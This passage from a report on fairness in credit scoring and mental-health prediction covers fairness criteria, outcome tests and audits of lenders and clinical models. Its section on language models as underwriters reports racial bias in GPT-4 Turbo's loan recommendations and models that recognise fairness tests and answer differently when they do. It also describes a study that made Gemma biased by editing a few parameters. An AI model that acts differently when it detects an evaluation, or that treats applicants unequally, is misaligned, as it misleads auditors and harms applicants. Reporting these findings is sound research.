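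| All people flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Flagged without the outcome | 90 of 900 | 180 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22.5% |

Suppose first that the outcome is a default and a flag means a refusal. The lender can point out that its refusals are equally accurate in both groups, since 40% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. But an applicant from group B who would have repaid is more than twice as likely to be refused as one from group A. The lender approves 85% of group A and 70% of group B, so its adverse impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths test.

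Suppose the outcome is an episode of depression and a flag means a call from a nurse. The programme reaches 60% of the people who will fall ill in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity, although the lender violated it with the same numbers. More healthy people in group B get an unnecessary call, but for most of them this is a small nuisance. If a flag instead led to a psychiatric ward or a police visit, the false alarms would be the main harm, and group B would have the same complaint as the refused borrowers.

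Any repair makes something else worse. To bring group B's false positive rate down to 10% while keeping the PPV at 40%, the model would have to flag only 27% of the people in group B who have the outcome. The lender would then approve 147 people who default, or the nurse would miss 147 people who fall ill, up from 80 in each case. Chouldechova found a similar effect with COMPAS, where equalising the false positive rates in this way would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

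The lender could also match the error rates by refusing about 110 more good applicants from group A, but this would help nobody in group B. A better solution would be to collect more informative data on group B, which might cut that group's false alarm rate to 10% without missing more defaults. Flags would then be right 60% of the time in group B and 40% in group A. The model would fail predictive parity even though no applicant was worse off than before, which is a good reason not to treat every failed criterion as a harm.

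Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. Besides calibration within groups, they ask that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't. Call these averages x and y. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

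p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. The model must then give a score of 100% to everyone who has the outcome and 0% to everyone who doesn't.

The two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, the three criteria can all hold at once, but they need not. In that case, even a useless model that gives everybody the same score satisfies them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly satisfying the criteria requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of assigning risk scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not remove the conflict.

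Suicide models are far from perfect predictors, but equal base rates are more realistic for some comparisons. At GGzE, recorded suicide incidents were about equally common among patients under 18 and older patients, so an auditor comparing these groups could reasonably expect a model to meet several fairness criteria at once.

### One threshold, different default rates

Auditors sometimes try to avoid these choices by looking only at how decisions turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed the best-known version, the outcome test. He reasoned that if a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard.

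Borrowers' default rates can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. Suppose a lender estimates every risk perfectly and refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10%. Applicants in group A have a risk of either 2% or 30%, and applicants in group B have a risk of either 8% or 30%. The lender accepts only the 2% and 8% applicants, so its borrowers from group A default 2% of the time and those from group B 8% of the time. An auditor who relied on the outcome test, which compares these default rates, would wrongly conclude that the lender had been too strict with group A.

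Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination means holding people near the threshold, or margin, to different standards, but a default rate averages over everyone who cleared it, including people well above it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make the outcome test's results misleading in practice as well as in theory.

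Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a partial remedy, which is to infer discrimination only when a group is approved less often and its borrowers repay more often. Under a single threshold, the safer group will normally have both more approvals and better repayment, so a group with fewer approvals but better repayment has probably faced a higher threshold. They prove this inference correct when one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated chance of repayment increases. Data from an online lending platform roughly fitted that condition. The test can still fail if risks are much more spread out in one group. In their counterexample, a single threshold produces approval rates of 50% and 38%, and the group with fewer approvals repays more often.

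Differences in PPV are just as ambiguous. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* reports that a clinic would have to screen 176 Black patients or 373 white patients to reach one who attempted suicide. The model may have underestimated Black patients' risk, so only those in the greatest danger got a high score. Or the scores may have been accurate, and a larger share of the Black patients above the threshold were far above it. Comparing how often Black and white patients with the same score attempted suicide would help distinguish these explanations.

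Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the argument to error rates. If a lender's advertising brings in many very safe applicants from group B, that group's false positive rate falls, even though the lender treats everyone as before. Forcing error rates to match can also cause harm. In the COMPAS data, matching them would mean replacing a single 25% risk threshold for detention with 17% for one group and 31% for the other, so judges would detain some people and release others who pose the same risk.

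Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This fits the ordinary idea that similar people deserve similar treatment. But they accept that different lending standards might be justified if those standards improved the distribution of wealth in the long run. The rule also depends on good estimates, and the most accurate ones may use race or sex.

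### Blind and aware models

Unlike an aware model, a blind model does not receive the protected trait. This can make its scores wrong, even though leaving the trait out seems like equal treatment. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women have identical credit files, and that 10% of the men and 6% of the women default. A blind model gives them all a risk of 8%. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 7% would then refuse everyone, including the women, whose actual default rate is below the threshold.

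COMPAS shows this pattern. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, but more than 60% of the men did. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that this promotes accuracy.

In lending, Coots and colleagues found that a blind model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, while an aware model was calibrated for every group they examined. They suggest that groups may differ in something the lender has not recorded, such as having relatives who can help when money is short. More data might close the gap, but nobody knows which data would be needed or whether lenders could collect them.

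A lender that leaves sex out of its model may overcharge women, which could amount to disparate impact, but including it is disparate treatment. People who care about fairness also disagree about whether models should use traits such as sex and race, because using them does not always favour the disadvantaged group. In the data that Coots and colleagues studied, a model that included race would have raised prices for Black borrowers and approved fewer of them.

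Someone who puts calibration first would accept that result, because each group would pay for its own risk. One objection is that a Black applicant with wealthy relatives would pay more because other Black borrowers lack them. Every predictor has this effect to some extent. People with short credit histories also pay for one another's defaults, but they can build up a longer history, while applicants can't change their race. Past discrimination may also be why other Black borrowers lack family wealth, in which case accurate pricing makes later borrowers pay for that discrimination.

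Hurlin and colleagues describe a compromise from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The developer includes the trait when fitting the model, so that other variables don't act as proxies for it, and then ignores its effect when scoring applicants, so two people with the same file get the same score. But the scores may still be miscalibrated because they leave out a real difference between the groups.

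The effect of adding race as an input varies by model. In a mortgage case study, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that adding race had little or no effect on fairness for three types of model, but showed some potential to improve outcomes for protected groups in a fourth, the random forest. An auditor can fit a model with and without race and compare the calibration of the two versions before anyone decides which to use.

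### When the decision offers help

A high credit-risk score disadvantages the applicant, whereas a high score in a screening programme usually leads to a test, a call or treatment. Chouldechova notes that some criminal-justice tools also direct support to high-risk people, but she analyses harm only where the label leads to a penalty. When a flag leads to help, members of a group whose risk is underestimated miss out on care, so the case for a group-aware model is stronger.

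Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this by predicting bowel cancer in 77,836 American adults. Doctors use family history to predict the disease, but Black participants were less likely to know theirs. A recorded family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by about 74% among white participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants. The race-blind model treated a blank family history as equally reassuring for everyone, so it underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers let the model account for race, Black participants went from 66% to 74% of the half it rated most at risk.

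The model's ability to rank patients improved only slightly, which shows that overall accuracy can barely change even when who gets screened changes a lot. Psychiatric records could distort a model's predictions in the same way wherever clinicians ask some groups fewer questions.

Other screening studies had similar results. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* reports that removing race made the model less accurate and substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that race-blind models remained miscalibrated even with family history and other factors added.

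But race adjustments have also harmed patients. A standard formula for kidney function once raised Black patients' results by about 16%, based on the conjecture that Black Americans had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four common arguments for removing race from medical risk models: race is a social category, nobody has shown that it causes the illness, using it may worsen inequalities, and many people find it offensive. The economist Charles Manski and colleagues have questioned all four. The first two are weak objections to using race for prediction, because a variable can predict an illness without being biological or causing it. Researchers can test whether each model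 worsens inequalities. Offence is harder to dismiss, since patients who resent the question may stop answering it or avoid the clinic.

Including race as a model input doesn't reliably help, either. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* describes a model that underestimated the risk of depression for women and for Black patients. Adding race and ethnicity did not improve its calibration or how well it distinguished patients who would become depressed from those who wouldn't.

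In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race made the model fail to identify more of the emergency patients whom hospitals later admitted. The share it identified fell from 54% to 43% among Black patients and from 49% to 39% among Hispanic patients, while overall accuracy did not change. Calibration was generally good with and without race, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed the drop.

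The case for a high threshold is also weaker when the decision offers help. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's reasoning, an institution should act when a person's risk exceeds the cost of acting divided by the benefit of preventing the outcome. If a follow-up call is worth fifty times its cost to someone who would otherwise fall ill, the threshold is 2%. A clinic should then tolerate many false alarms, and differences between groups in missed cases matter much more than differences in unnecessary calls. Unnecessary calls matter more if the nurse has time for only fifty calls a week, because each one may take the place of a call to someone who is ill.

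### When the recorded diagnoses are biased

All the criteria except demographic parity depend on knowing who had the outcome. Suppose that 200 people in each group of 1,000 are depressed, but clinicians have diagnosed all 200 in group A and only 100 in group B. A model flags 60% of the diagnosed patients in each group, so an auditor who works from the records reports that it satisfies equal opportunity. If the model flags only 10% of the depressed people in group B who were never diagnosed, it has flagged 70 of the group's 200 depressed people, or 35%, compared with 60% in group A. The auditor would also count ten of those 70 as false alarms because their records show no diagnosis.

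An aware model, which knows each person's group, can make this worse. According to the records, depression is half as common in group B, so the model will tend to lower everyone's score there. Its scores will be well calibrated to the diagnoses but will underestimate the risk of illness. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may fail in this way when the label is biased. The argument for aware models in health care therefore holds only where the outcome is recorded about equally well in every group. Cancer registries may meet this condition, but depression diagnoses may not.

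Bad records can create the conflict between criteria. The two groups in this example have the same true rate of depression, so with correct diagnoses a model could satisfy all the criteria at once.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend choosing an outcome that is less open to bias, such as arrests for violence rather than for minor drug offences. In mental health, researchers could interview a random sample from each group, including people without a diagnosis, and compare the model's flags with the interview results. Demographic parity is also more useful here than in lending. If surveys suggest that depression is about equally common in two groups, and a model flags one group half as often as the other, underdiagnosis is a likely explanation.

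### What an auditor can measure

For credit, Hurlin and colleagues cite a comparison of criteria that recommends equalised odds, because the two kinds of error have different costs. An auditor can seldom calculate equalised odds properly, since nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The adverse impact ratio needs only the decisions and each applicant's group, which partly explains its popularity, but a low ratio can result from either bias or a real difference in risk. It makes sense to use the ratio to find gaps and then check calibration on the loans the lender made. If a gap remains and the scores are calibrated, the next step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

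None of these measures shows what a refused applicant would have to do to get a loan. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, give the example of two refused applicants, one of whom needs $200 more income to qualify and the other $400. In mortgage data, they found that refused women were further from approval than refused men even when the model met the usual fairness criteria. Training the model to reduce that difference more than halved it, with modest changes in the model's predictions.

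In a mental-health screening programme, clinicians can in principle follow up everyone, flagged or not, so a natural first measure is the share of ill people in each group whom the model flags. This is best measured before staff act on the scores, because a patient who stays well thanks to early help will later look like a false alarm. The audit should also report calibration. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, a checklist for evaluating medical models, calls for reporting, for each racial and ethnic group, both calibration and how well the model distinguishes patients who have the outcome from those who don't. It warns that when an illness is more common in one group than in another, whether a model appears biased may depend on the measure used.

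## Evidence of bias in credit scoring

Studies of real loans disagree about whether credit models are biased and which groups they harm. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from how the studies measure bias. For example, a lender can approve a group less often than others and still charge its members too little for their risk. An auditor who compared approval rates would find bias against the group, while one who compared prices with risk would find bias in its favour.

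### A profit test of 79,251 loans

Researchers who study lending algorithms usually see only some of the variables the lender used. They compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit scores, and check whether one group still pays more. If the lender's model also uses hundreds of other variables, researchers can wrongly attribute to race a difference that those variables explain. Researchers who have every variable can still miss bias, because a model that isn't given race quotes the same price to any two people with identical files. The comparison will therefore show no effect of race, even if the model misjudges the risk of a whole group.

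Coots and colleagues had every variable in the model of the American platform they audited, so they needed another test and used a version of Gary Becker's outcome test that compares profits instead of default rates. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough to make up for their extra defaults, so it should earn about the same return from every group. If one group is more profitable than the others, its members have probably paid too much for their risk. Comparing profits largely avoids the problem of infra-marginality, because each borrower's price should already reflect their risk.

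Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to each of two groups, charges everyone 20% interest, and gets nothing back from those who default. If eight people in the first group default, the other 92 repay $110,400, a return of 10.4%. If ten people in the second group default, the lender collects $108,000 and earns 8%. It has undercharged the second group, where it would need to charge about 22.7% to earn the same return as in the first.

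Real borrowers repay monthly, and money that arrives sooner is worth more. The researchers therefore used the internal rate of return, which is the rate r that makes the repayments worth exactly as much as the money lent:

loan = payment₁/(1 + r) + payment₂/(1 + r)² + payment₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The researchers started with 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. The platform had not asked borrowers their race or gender, so it estimated the probability of each from names and addresses. For each group, the researchers added up the money paid out and received each month, weighted by those probabilities, and calculated the yearly return on the total.

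| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black and Hispanic borrowers paid almost the same average rate, although Black borrowers defaulted more often. Women and men also paid almost the same rate, although women defaulted less often. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men paid low rates and women paid high ones. An auditor who looked only at interest rates would have concluded that Black borrowers were overcharged, because they paid more than white borrowers on average.

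The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the gaps in profit, and neither fit the results. The platform deliberately sought a higher return on riskier loans, but this should have made Black borrowers and men more profitable than most other groups, and they were less profitable. Black borrowers and men might also shop around more and accept only cheap offers. But similar gaps remained when the researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

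The remaining possible explanation was errors in the platform's risk estimates. The researchers' blind model, built to replace the withheld risk score, misestimated the risk of Black borrowers and women. To check whether the real score had the same flaw, the researchers compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, whom the platform had presumably judged about equally risky. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

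The usual measure of a credit model's accuracy, AUC ("area under the curve"), would not have revealed this. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The blind model scored 0.665. An aware model, which also used the estimates of race and gender, scored 0.667, so it correctly ordered only about two more such pairs in every thousand. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that halved everyone's estimated risk would keep the same AUC.

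Switching to the aware model would still have changed who got loans and at what interest rate. In a simulation, approval rates fell by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They rose by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The average interest rate rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. Women's average rate barely changed, perhaps because the additional women approved were riskier than those the platform already accepted. American lenders could not legally use such a model, so the simulation only shows the size of the errors.

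### Why the result is surprising, and what it leaves untested

On this platform, the credit algorithm underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, whereas many people worry that such algorithms learn from past discrimination and exaggerate that risk. Past discrimination may still be part of the cause if it left Black borrowers with less family wealth to fall back on.

Other studies have found similar errors. Coots and colleagues cite research in which consumer credit scores underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, and business credit scores did the same for minority owners. Another study found that credit scores overestimated women's risk in subprime lending, which serves people with poor credit records.

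A loan priced low for its risk can still be hard to repay. More than one in eight Black borrowers on the platform defaulted, and a default makes the next loan harder to get. The finding is better evidence of harm to women than to Black borrowers, because women paid more than their repayment record justified.

The test covers only people who received a loan. If the platform had refused some Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price, its returns would have been equal across groups and the researchers would have found nothing wrong. The audit therefore can't show whether the platform refused applicants fairly, and it leaves out people who never applied.

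Estimating race from names and addresses also means that some white borrowers count partly as Black and some Black borrowers partly as white. This tends to shrink the measured gaps, so the true differences may be larger. The platform could not estimate race for 15% of the borrowers or gender for 17%. All the loans came from one company and one year, and their three-year terms ran through the pandemic, when job losses and emergency payments may have changed who defaulted. Coots and colleagues expect similar patterns at other lenders but acknowledge that the size and direction of the gaps could differ.

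### Earlier studies of mortgages

Earlier research, mostly on American mortgages, found less favourable results for minority borrowers. In a 2022 paper, Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace studied mortgage rates using the pricing rules of the government-backed bodies that guarantee or insure many mortgages. Those bodies take on most of the default risk and set the charge for it, so a lender has little credit-related reason to charge two borrowers in the same risk category different rates. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that the study found Latino and Black borrowers paid more, and that the gap was smaller at algorithmic lenders than at traditional ones but still large enough to matter.

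The two findings are compatible because a lender can overcharge people either by misjudging their risk or by noticing that they are unlikely to look elsewhere. The mortgage study removed most of the default risk from the comparison, so the remaining price gap may largely reflect how much lenders thought they could charge. On the personal-loan platform, errors in estimating risk seem to have mattered more.

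Andreas Fuster and colleagues, also in 2022, studied what happens when a mortgage lender replaces a traditional model with machine learning. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, the new model predicted default better and expanded lending overall, but it could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. Aldridge and Krawciw add that outcomes also became more unequal within each group. The main cause was the model's flexibility, not variables that stood in for race. For example, a simple model might lower its estimate of risk by the same amount for every extra $10,000 of income. A flexible model might detect that income matters much more for people with few savings, and raise its estimate of risk for everyone with low income and low savings. If Black applicants are more likely than white applicants to be in that position, the gap widens even though the model has become more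 accurate.

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson report that credit scores are noisier, or less precise, for people with thin credit files, who have little borrowing history for a model to use. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a 4% risk of default, the other half have a 20% risk, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. If the first group has thick files, the lender can tell the two halves apart and approves the safer one. If the second group has thin files, everyone in it looks the same, so the model gives them all the average risk of 12% and the lender refuses them all.

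The scores in this example are calibrated for both groups, and a profit test would find no bias because the second group has no loans to examine. Yet half of that group would have been good customers. A more sophisticated algorithm can't help them without more information. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited could likewise be refusing many reliable Black applicants with thin files while undercharging the Black applicants it accepts.

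*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential data on mortgage applications to estimate how much of the racial gap in refusals comes from lenders treating similar applicants differently. Minority applicants tended to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Differences like these explained most of the gap, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. The data also included recommendations from government underwriting software that doesn't consider race. These reflected risk factors not recorded elsewhere in the data, which explained at least part of the remainder.

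This is good evidence that loan officers' prejudice now accounts for little of the gap. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves. If credit scores are noisier for minority applicants, a researcher who compares people with equal scores treats that noise as a legitimate difference in risk, so the result doesn't reflect any unfairness in the score.

Automation may also narrow racial gaps in access to credit while widening gaps in its cost. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer, but that minority borrowers paid almost the same as white borrowers. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost slightly larger. Lenders that automate may differ from others in other ways, so this doesn't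 prove that automation caused the change. But an audit of refusals alone would make automation look better than one that also covered prices.

### Accuracy and approval gaps at a European lender

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The default rate within a year was 15.2%. Besides income and debts, the data covered how often applicants opened the lender's app, how much they shopped online, and how they did on psychological tests. The lender had no record of ethnicity, so Alcarva identified a disadvantaged group from postcodes and the likely origin of surnames.

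The simplest model was a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each variable. The neural network, which could also learn complicated combinations of variables, was more accurate, but its adverse impact ratio was further below four-fifths.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression after reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |
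| Boosted decision trees with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The last two rows show attempts to narrow the gap. Reweighing makes some past borrowers count more than others when the developer fits the model. In its standard form, each borrower's weight is

weight = (share of borrowers in the group × share of borrowers with the outcome) ÷ share of borrowers with both.

Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up 20% of borrowers, and 85% of all borrowers repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, 17% of borrowers would be members of the disadvantaged group who repaid. If the actual figure is 16%, each member who repaid gets a weight of 17/16, or about 1.06. Members who defaulted make up 4% of borrowers instead of the expected 3%, so each gets a weight of 0.75. The model then learns as if both groups had repaid at the same rate.

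Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's workings, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. A third method, which Alcarva applied to the neural network, changes some decisions close to the threshold without changing the model. It raised the ratio to 0.81.

Reweighing reduced the AUC by 0.011. In a thousand pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model would rank about 11 more in the wrong order. Alcarva concludes that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. However, more ambitious corrections can cost lenders more. Fang and colleagues tried to equalise how much refused men and women would have to change to qualify. One version of their method cut the difference by more than 90% but raised the lender's expected losses.

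A higher ratio may not be an improvement. Alcarva estimates that the odds of default were about 43% higher in the disadvantaged group than its members' finances would suggest. If so, a blind model would underestimate the group's risk, as Coots and colleagues found for Black borrowers in the United States, and reweighing would make the underestimate worse. The two studies may have found much the same pattern but interpreted it differently, because Alcarva compared approvals, where the group appeared disadvantaged, and Coots and colleagues compared profits, where it appeared to receive favourable prices.

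Alcarva's figures also conflict with one another. The reported approval gap of 5.7 percentage points and the ratio of 0.67 can both be correct only if the model approved about 12% of one group and 17% of the other. A model that refused more than 80% of applicants when only 15% default could be right at most about a third of the time, but the paper reports an accuracy of 78.5%. It also states that no model used the group as an input, yet lists the group among the variables in the logistic regression. And it has a repayment record for every application, although a lender can observe repayment only on loans it made. The results fit the older finding that flexible models can widen gaps, but the exact numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

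### Language models as underwriters

Lenders rarely use language models as their main credit scorers, because specialised models usually predict better from tables of figures. But language models can read bank statements and other documents, and bias in how they interpret these could affect a later credit decision. Researchers mostly look for this bias with vignette tests, in which they give a model the same application several times and change only the applicant's apparent group.

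Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each by labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what rate. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. In the main results, the approval gap was about as large as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gap was wider for applicants with weaker finances, and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

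These recommendations made no commercial sense, because in a separate sample of 1,000 mortgages that lenders had issued, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. The model offered them similar rates when the prompt left out race, once Bowen and colleagues accounted for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. After the same adjustments, including race in the prompt led the model to offer Black borrowers rates about 0.43 points higher, according to slides that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title.

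Real lenders would seldom include an applicant's race in a prompt, but they would often include a name. When prompts used names that most Americans associate with one race instead of stating race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. When prompts instead used cities with many or few Black residents, only a small interest gap remained. An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap even when the prompt stated race, and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. This result is encouraging, but it also means that a lender's choice of wording can determine whether its system discriminates.

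Newer models have done better in tests of this kind. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the person's name. The models rated some applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected others, and ranked others in groups of four. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 planned tests showed a difference between racial groups. The uncorrected ratings showed a slight advantage for Black applicants.

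The result is more certain for ratings than for rankings. In lending, the ranking test could not reliably detect a penalty smaller than about 0.13 places, which is twice the largest penalty in the earlier study of charitable aid that prompted the research. Because the researchers signaled race only through names, they did not test whether the models would ignore race if a document stated it, the condition in which GPT-4 Turbo did worst.

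When shown four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, they nearly always identified it as a fairness test. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed stronger and weaker applications so that no single request looked like a test. In those rankings, being listed first helped an applicant by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or ethnicity.

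A model may process race internally even when its decisions are equal across racial groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names at the same rate, but the difference between its internal calculations for the two versions grew through most of its 48 layers, or stages of processing. When the researchers multiplied the average difference and added it back in at a middle layer, nearly all the decisions reversed in one direction and few in the other. A second model, Qwen 2.5, showed the opposite imbalance.

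The researchers amplified the signal artificially, so the experiment shows that information about race could sway the model, but not that it does so in ordinary use. A more practical concern is that lenders could introduce bias when they adapt a model to their own needs. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its billions of parameters. A lender that retrains a model after testing it should therefore test it again.

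Some tests have found bias in favour of groups that lenders have historically disadvantaged. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decision but did not appear in its written reasoning, where a lender might look for them. On loan applications, five models favoured women, and two, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B, favoured ethnic minorities. Signs of the applicant's language proficiency also affected three models' decisions, which could matter a great deal to recent immigrants.

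Even when a lender's approvals are fair, the document checks that precede them can be biased. *MortarBench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added deposits that differed only in the sender's name to applicants' bank statements, then asked models which ones might have come from abroad. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits from senders with English names. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged all 120 deposits from senders with Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin Chinese names. The question invited the models to guess from very little evidence, but a better system would have answered that a name doesn't show where money came from. In a real application, such a flag could lead to extra questions and delays for customers whose relatives have such names, even if the lender eventually approved them all.

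### Women and credit outside the United States

Evidence on gender is much scarcer outside the United States, and the findings are mixed. At Alcarva's Southern European lender, the adverse impact ratio for gender was 1.07, so men and women had similar approval rates. Women could still have faced a stricter standard if they repaid more reliably than men with similar files, as they did on the American platform.

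In many poorer countries, women may be at a disadvantage before a model scores them. Lending apps there build credit scores from data on applicants' phones and offer small loans to people whom banks have ignored. In *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) studied the companies behind these apps through interviews, app reviews and a survey of one lender's customers in Kenya. Women and men both said the loans had helped them, but they differed in their access to the apps and how they used them. Smith argues that the companies pay too little attention to these differences, and that models that ignore gender can reward financial and digital habits more common among men.

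A model might learn that people who use their phones heavily tend to repay. A woman who shares a phone with her husband would then get a low score, however reliable she was. Leaving gender out of the model would not help her, and an audit of approval rates would miss her if she had no phone on which to apply. Smith's research helps explain how such barriers arise, but it does not measure whether the models wrongly refuse more women than men. Measuring that would require the lenders' repayment records, broken down by gender.

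### What data would settle the disagreements

The most useful missing data concern applicants whom lenders refused. A lender could approve a small random sample of those just below its threshold and see who repays. Some app-based lenders already make random loans when they enter a new country, to learn which customers are reliable. This costs money, and those who default may end up worse off, so the loans should be small. But the results would show whether a model turns away more good borrowers from one group than from another, which the profit test can't show.

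Researchers also need self-reported race and gender, which American lenders generally can't collect for loans other than mortgages. Mortgage records include both, but the public files leave out credit scores. A regulator could link each mortgage application to the lender's own risk score, the price offered and the later repayments, then run the profit test to see whether Black borrowers are less profitable there too. If they were more profitable, the difference from personal loans would probably come from how lenders set prices and how much borrowers shop around.

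A lender could test the thin-file explanation by scoring the same applicants with and without their bank account records. If the extra data helped it recognise many more good borrowers among people with short credit histories, the old scores left out useful information. If it still underestimated Black borrowers' risk, their credit files and bank records must both be missing something, such as how much help they get from relatives.

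For language models, the most valuable evidence would come from testing the systems lenders use, with the lenders' own instructions, retraining and documents. Testers could change the name, address or stated race in real files and follow each version from the first document check to the final price. They would need to repeat the test whenever the lender changed the model or the prompt, since adding a single sentence to the prompt closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap.

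## Evidence of bias in models that predict or detect mental illness

Developers train mental-health models on service records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions or suicide attempts, which may not show who was ill. The clearest evidence of the problems this can cause comes from general medicine, where researchers could check a model against blood tests as well as bills.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

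American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

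The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

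Cost understated how sick Black patients were, because their care cost about $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but some Black patients may have lacked transport or time off work, distrusted doctors, or received worse treatment from them. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

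To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. None used race, and they differed only in what they predicted:

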